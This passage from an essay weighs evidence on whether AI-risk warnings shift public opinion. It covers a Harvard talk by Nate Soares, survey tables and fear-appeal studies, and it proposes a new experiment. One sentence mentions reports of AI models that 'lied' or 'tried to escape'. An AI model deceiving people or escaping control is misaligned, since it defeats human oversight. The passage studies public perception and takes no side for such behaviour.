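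The change of questions is also a problem for the result on safety testing. If the later questions prompted more doubt, confidence would have fallen whatever people had read. The Doomsday group was compared only with its own earlier answers, so this explanation remains possible. The result for AI's effect on society is firmer because people answered the same question twice.

The main finding may be more useful than the Doomsday one for assessing the charge of alarmism. People who report that an AI model "lied" or "tried to escape" are sometimes accused of frightening the public by describing AI in human terms. But the facts in a text seem to affect readers more than the verbs do, at least over half an hour or so of reading. Hou and colleagues caution that years of exposure to such language could still have an effect.

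### An evening at Harvard

The largest published shift in opinion about extinction comes from the Harvard event in March 2026, where the median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent. The paper on the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, is by Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who moderated it, and Nate Soares, who spoke about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience therefore heard the phrase that Trippenbach and colleagues expected people to dismiss.

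Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Attendees answered the same anonymous questions on their phones before and after the event. One question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies develop the technology largely unimpeded.

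The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. The average estimate rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. People who knew least about the subject moved most, as the table shows. (It leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.)

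| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Bayes' rule predicts that pattern, since people who already know an argument learn nothing from hearing it again. The same pattern would also appear if newcomers were simply easier to persuade. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, but ten is too few to show that experts found the talk unconvincing.

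The event had no control group, and everyone there had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. They began with a median of 50 percent, ten times the median among AI researchers in late 2023. The researchers were not asked to assume that nobody would restrain the companies, which may explain some of the gap. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 129 answered the first survey, and 40 of those did not answer the second. If unimpressed people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the average rise is too high. Some people may also have given a higher number to be polite. Soares, who co-wrote both the survey and the book, had an obvious interest in the result.

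The attendees may still have been right to change their minds. Moving from 50 to 70 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, because the odds go from 1 to 1 to 7 to 3. Soares would have given the talk in any case, so only his arguments could justify the change. Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is a lot for an hour's discussion of a question experts disagree about.

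### What nobody has varied

These AI studies all measured opinions in a single session, so they can't show whether any change lasted a month. The effects of fear appeals about health sometimes last. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 27 samples with a delay of more than two weeks, and the effects in those samples were no weaker than on the first day. But those campaigns usually had a simple message about a familiar danger, and few people spent the following weeks hearing prominent critics call the danger a hoax.

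No experiment has compared the same AI warning from different messengers, such as a company executive, a university researcher and an employee who has resigned. Few fear appeal experiments varied the source either, so Tannenbaum and colleagues couldn't estimate how much it matters. But their collection includes a 1975 experiment in which Fukada urged women to get tested for syphilis and varied both the source's credibility and the reassurance that a test would help. The table gives the effect of the frightening message in each case, in standard deviations.

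| | Less credible source | More credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Without reassurance | −0.19 | 0.58 |
| With reassurance | 0.31 | 0.89 |

Each figure is based on 76 women, so the pattern is only suggestive. In another small experiment, the less credible source did slightly better. If something like Fukada's result held for AI, the worst combination would be a distrusted speaker who offers no remedy, which is how many listeners already see AI executives.

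The most important thing these experiments left out is the quality of the evidence. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines and Hou and colleagues' packet raised concern, but nobody compared a well-supported warning with a poorly supported one. Researchers count a fear appeal as a success if people move towards its recommendation, whether or not the danger is real. In 1974 Smart and Fejer tested frightening messages about drugs. The messages about marijuana had no effect on people who didn't use it and a slightly negative effect on users. The message about a drug the researchers had made up had an effect of 1.66, one of the largest in the collection.

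People who had no experience of the drug could judge only by the message, and they believed it. Most people are in the same position when they first hear about superintelligence. A rise in concern therefore doesn't prove that the public now understands the danger, but the concern may still be justified, since people would have been right to believe the same message about a real drug.

An experiment could separate the effect of evidence from the effect of frightening language. Researchers could write four warnings about AI, two about a danger with strong evidence, such as break-ins to computer networks, and two about a danger with weak evidence. One warning in each pair would use calm language and the other frightening language. If people attended mainly to the evidence, the well-supported warnings would change their views more than the poorly supported ones in either style. If the frightening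 versions changed people's views equally whatever the evidence, critics would have a point about how warnings spread, but they would still have to look at the evidence to learn which warnings were accurate.
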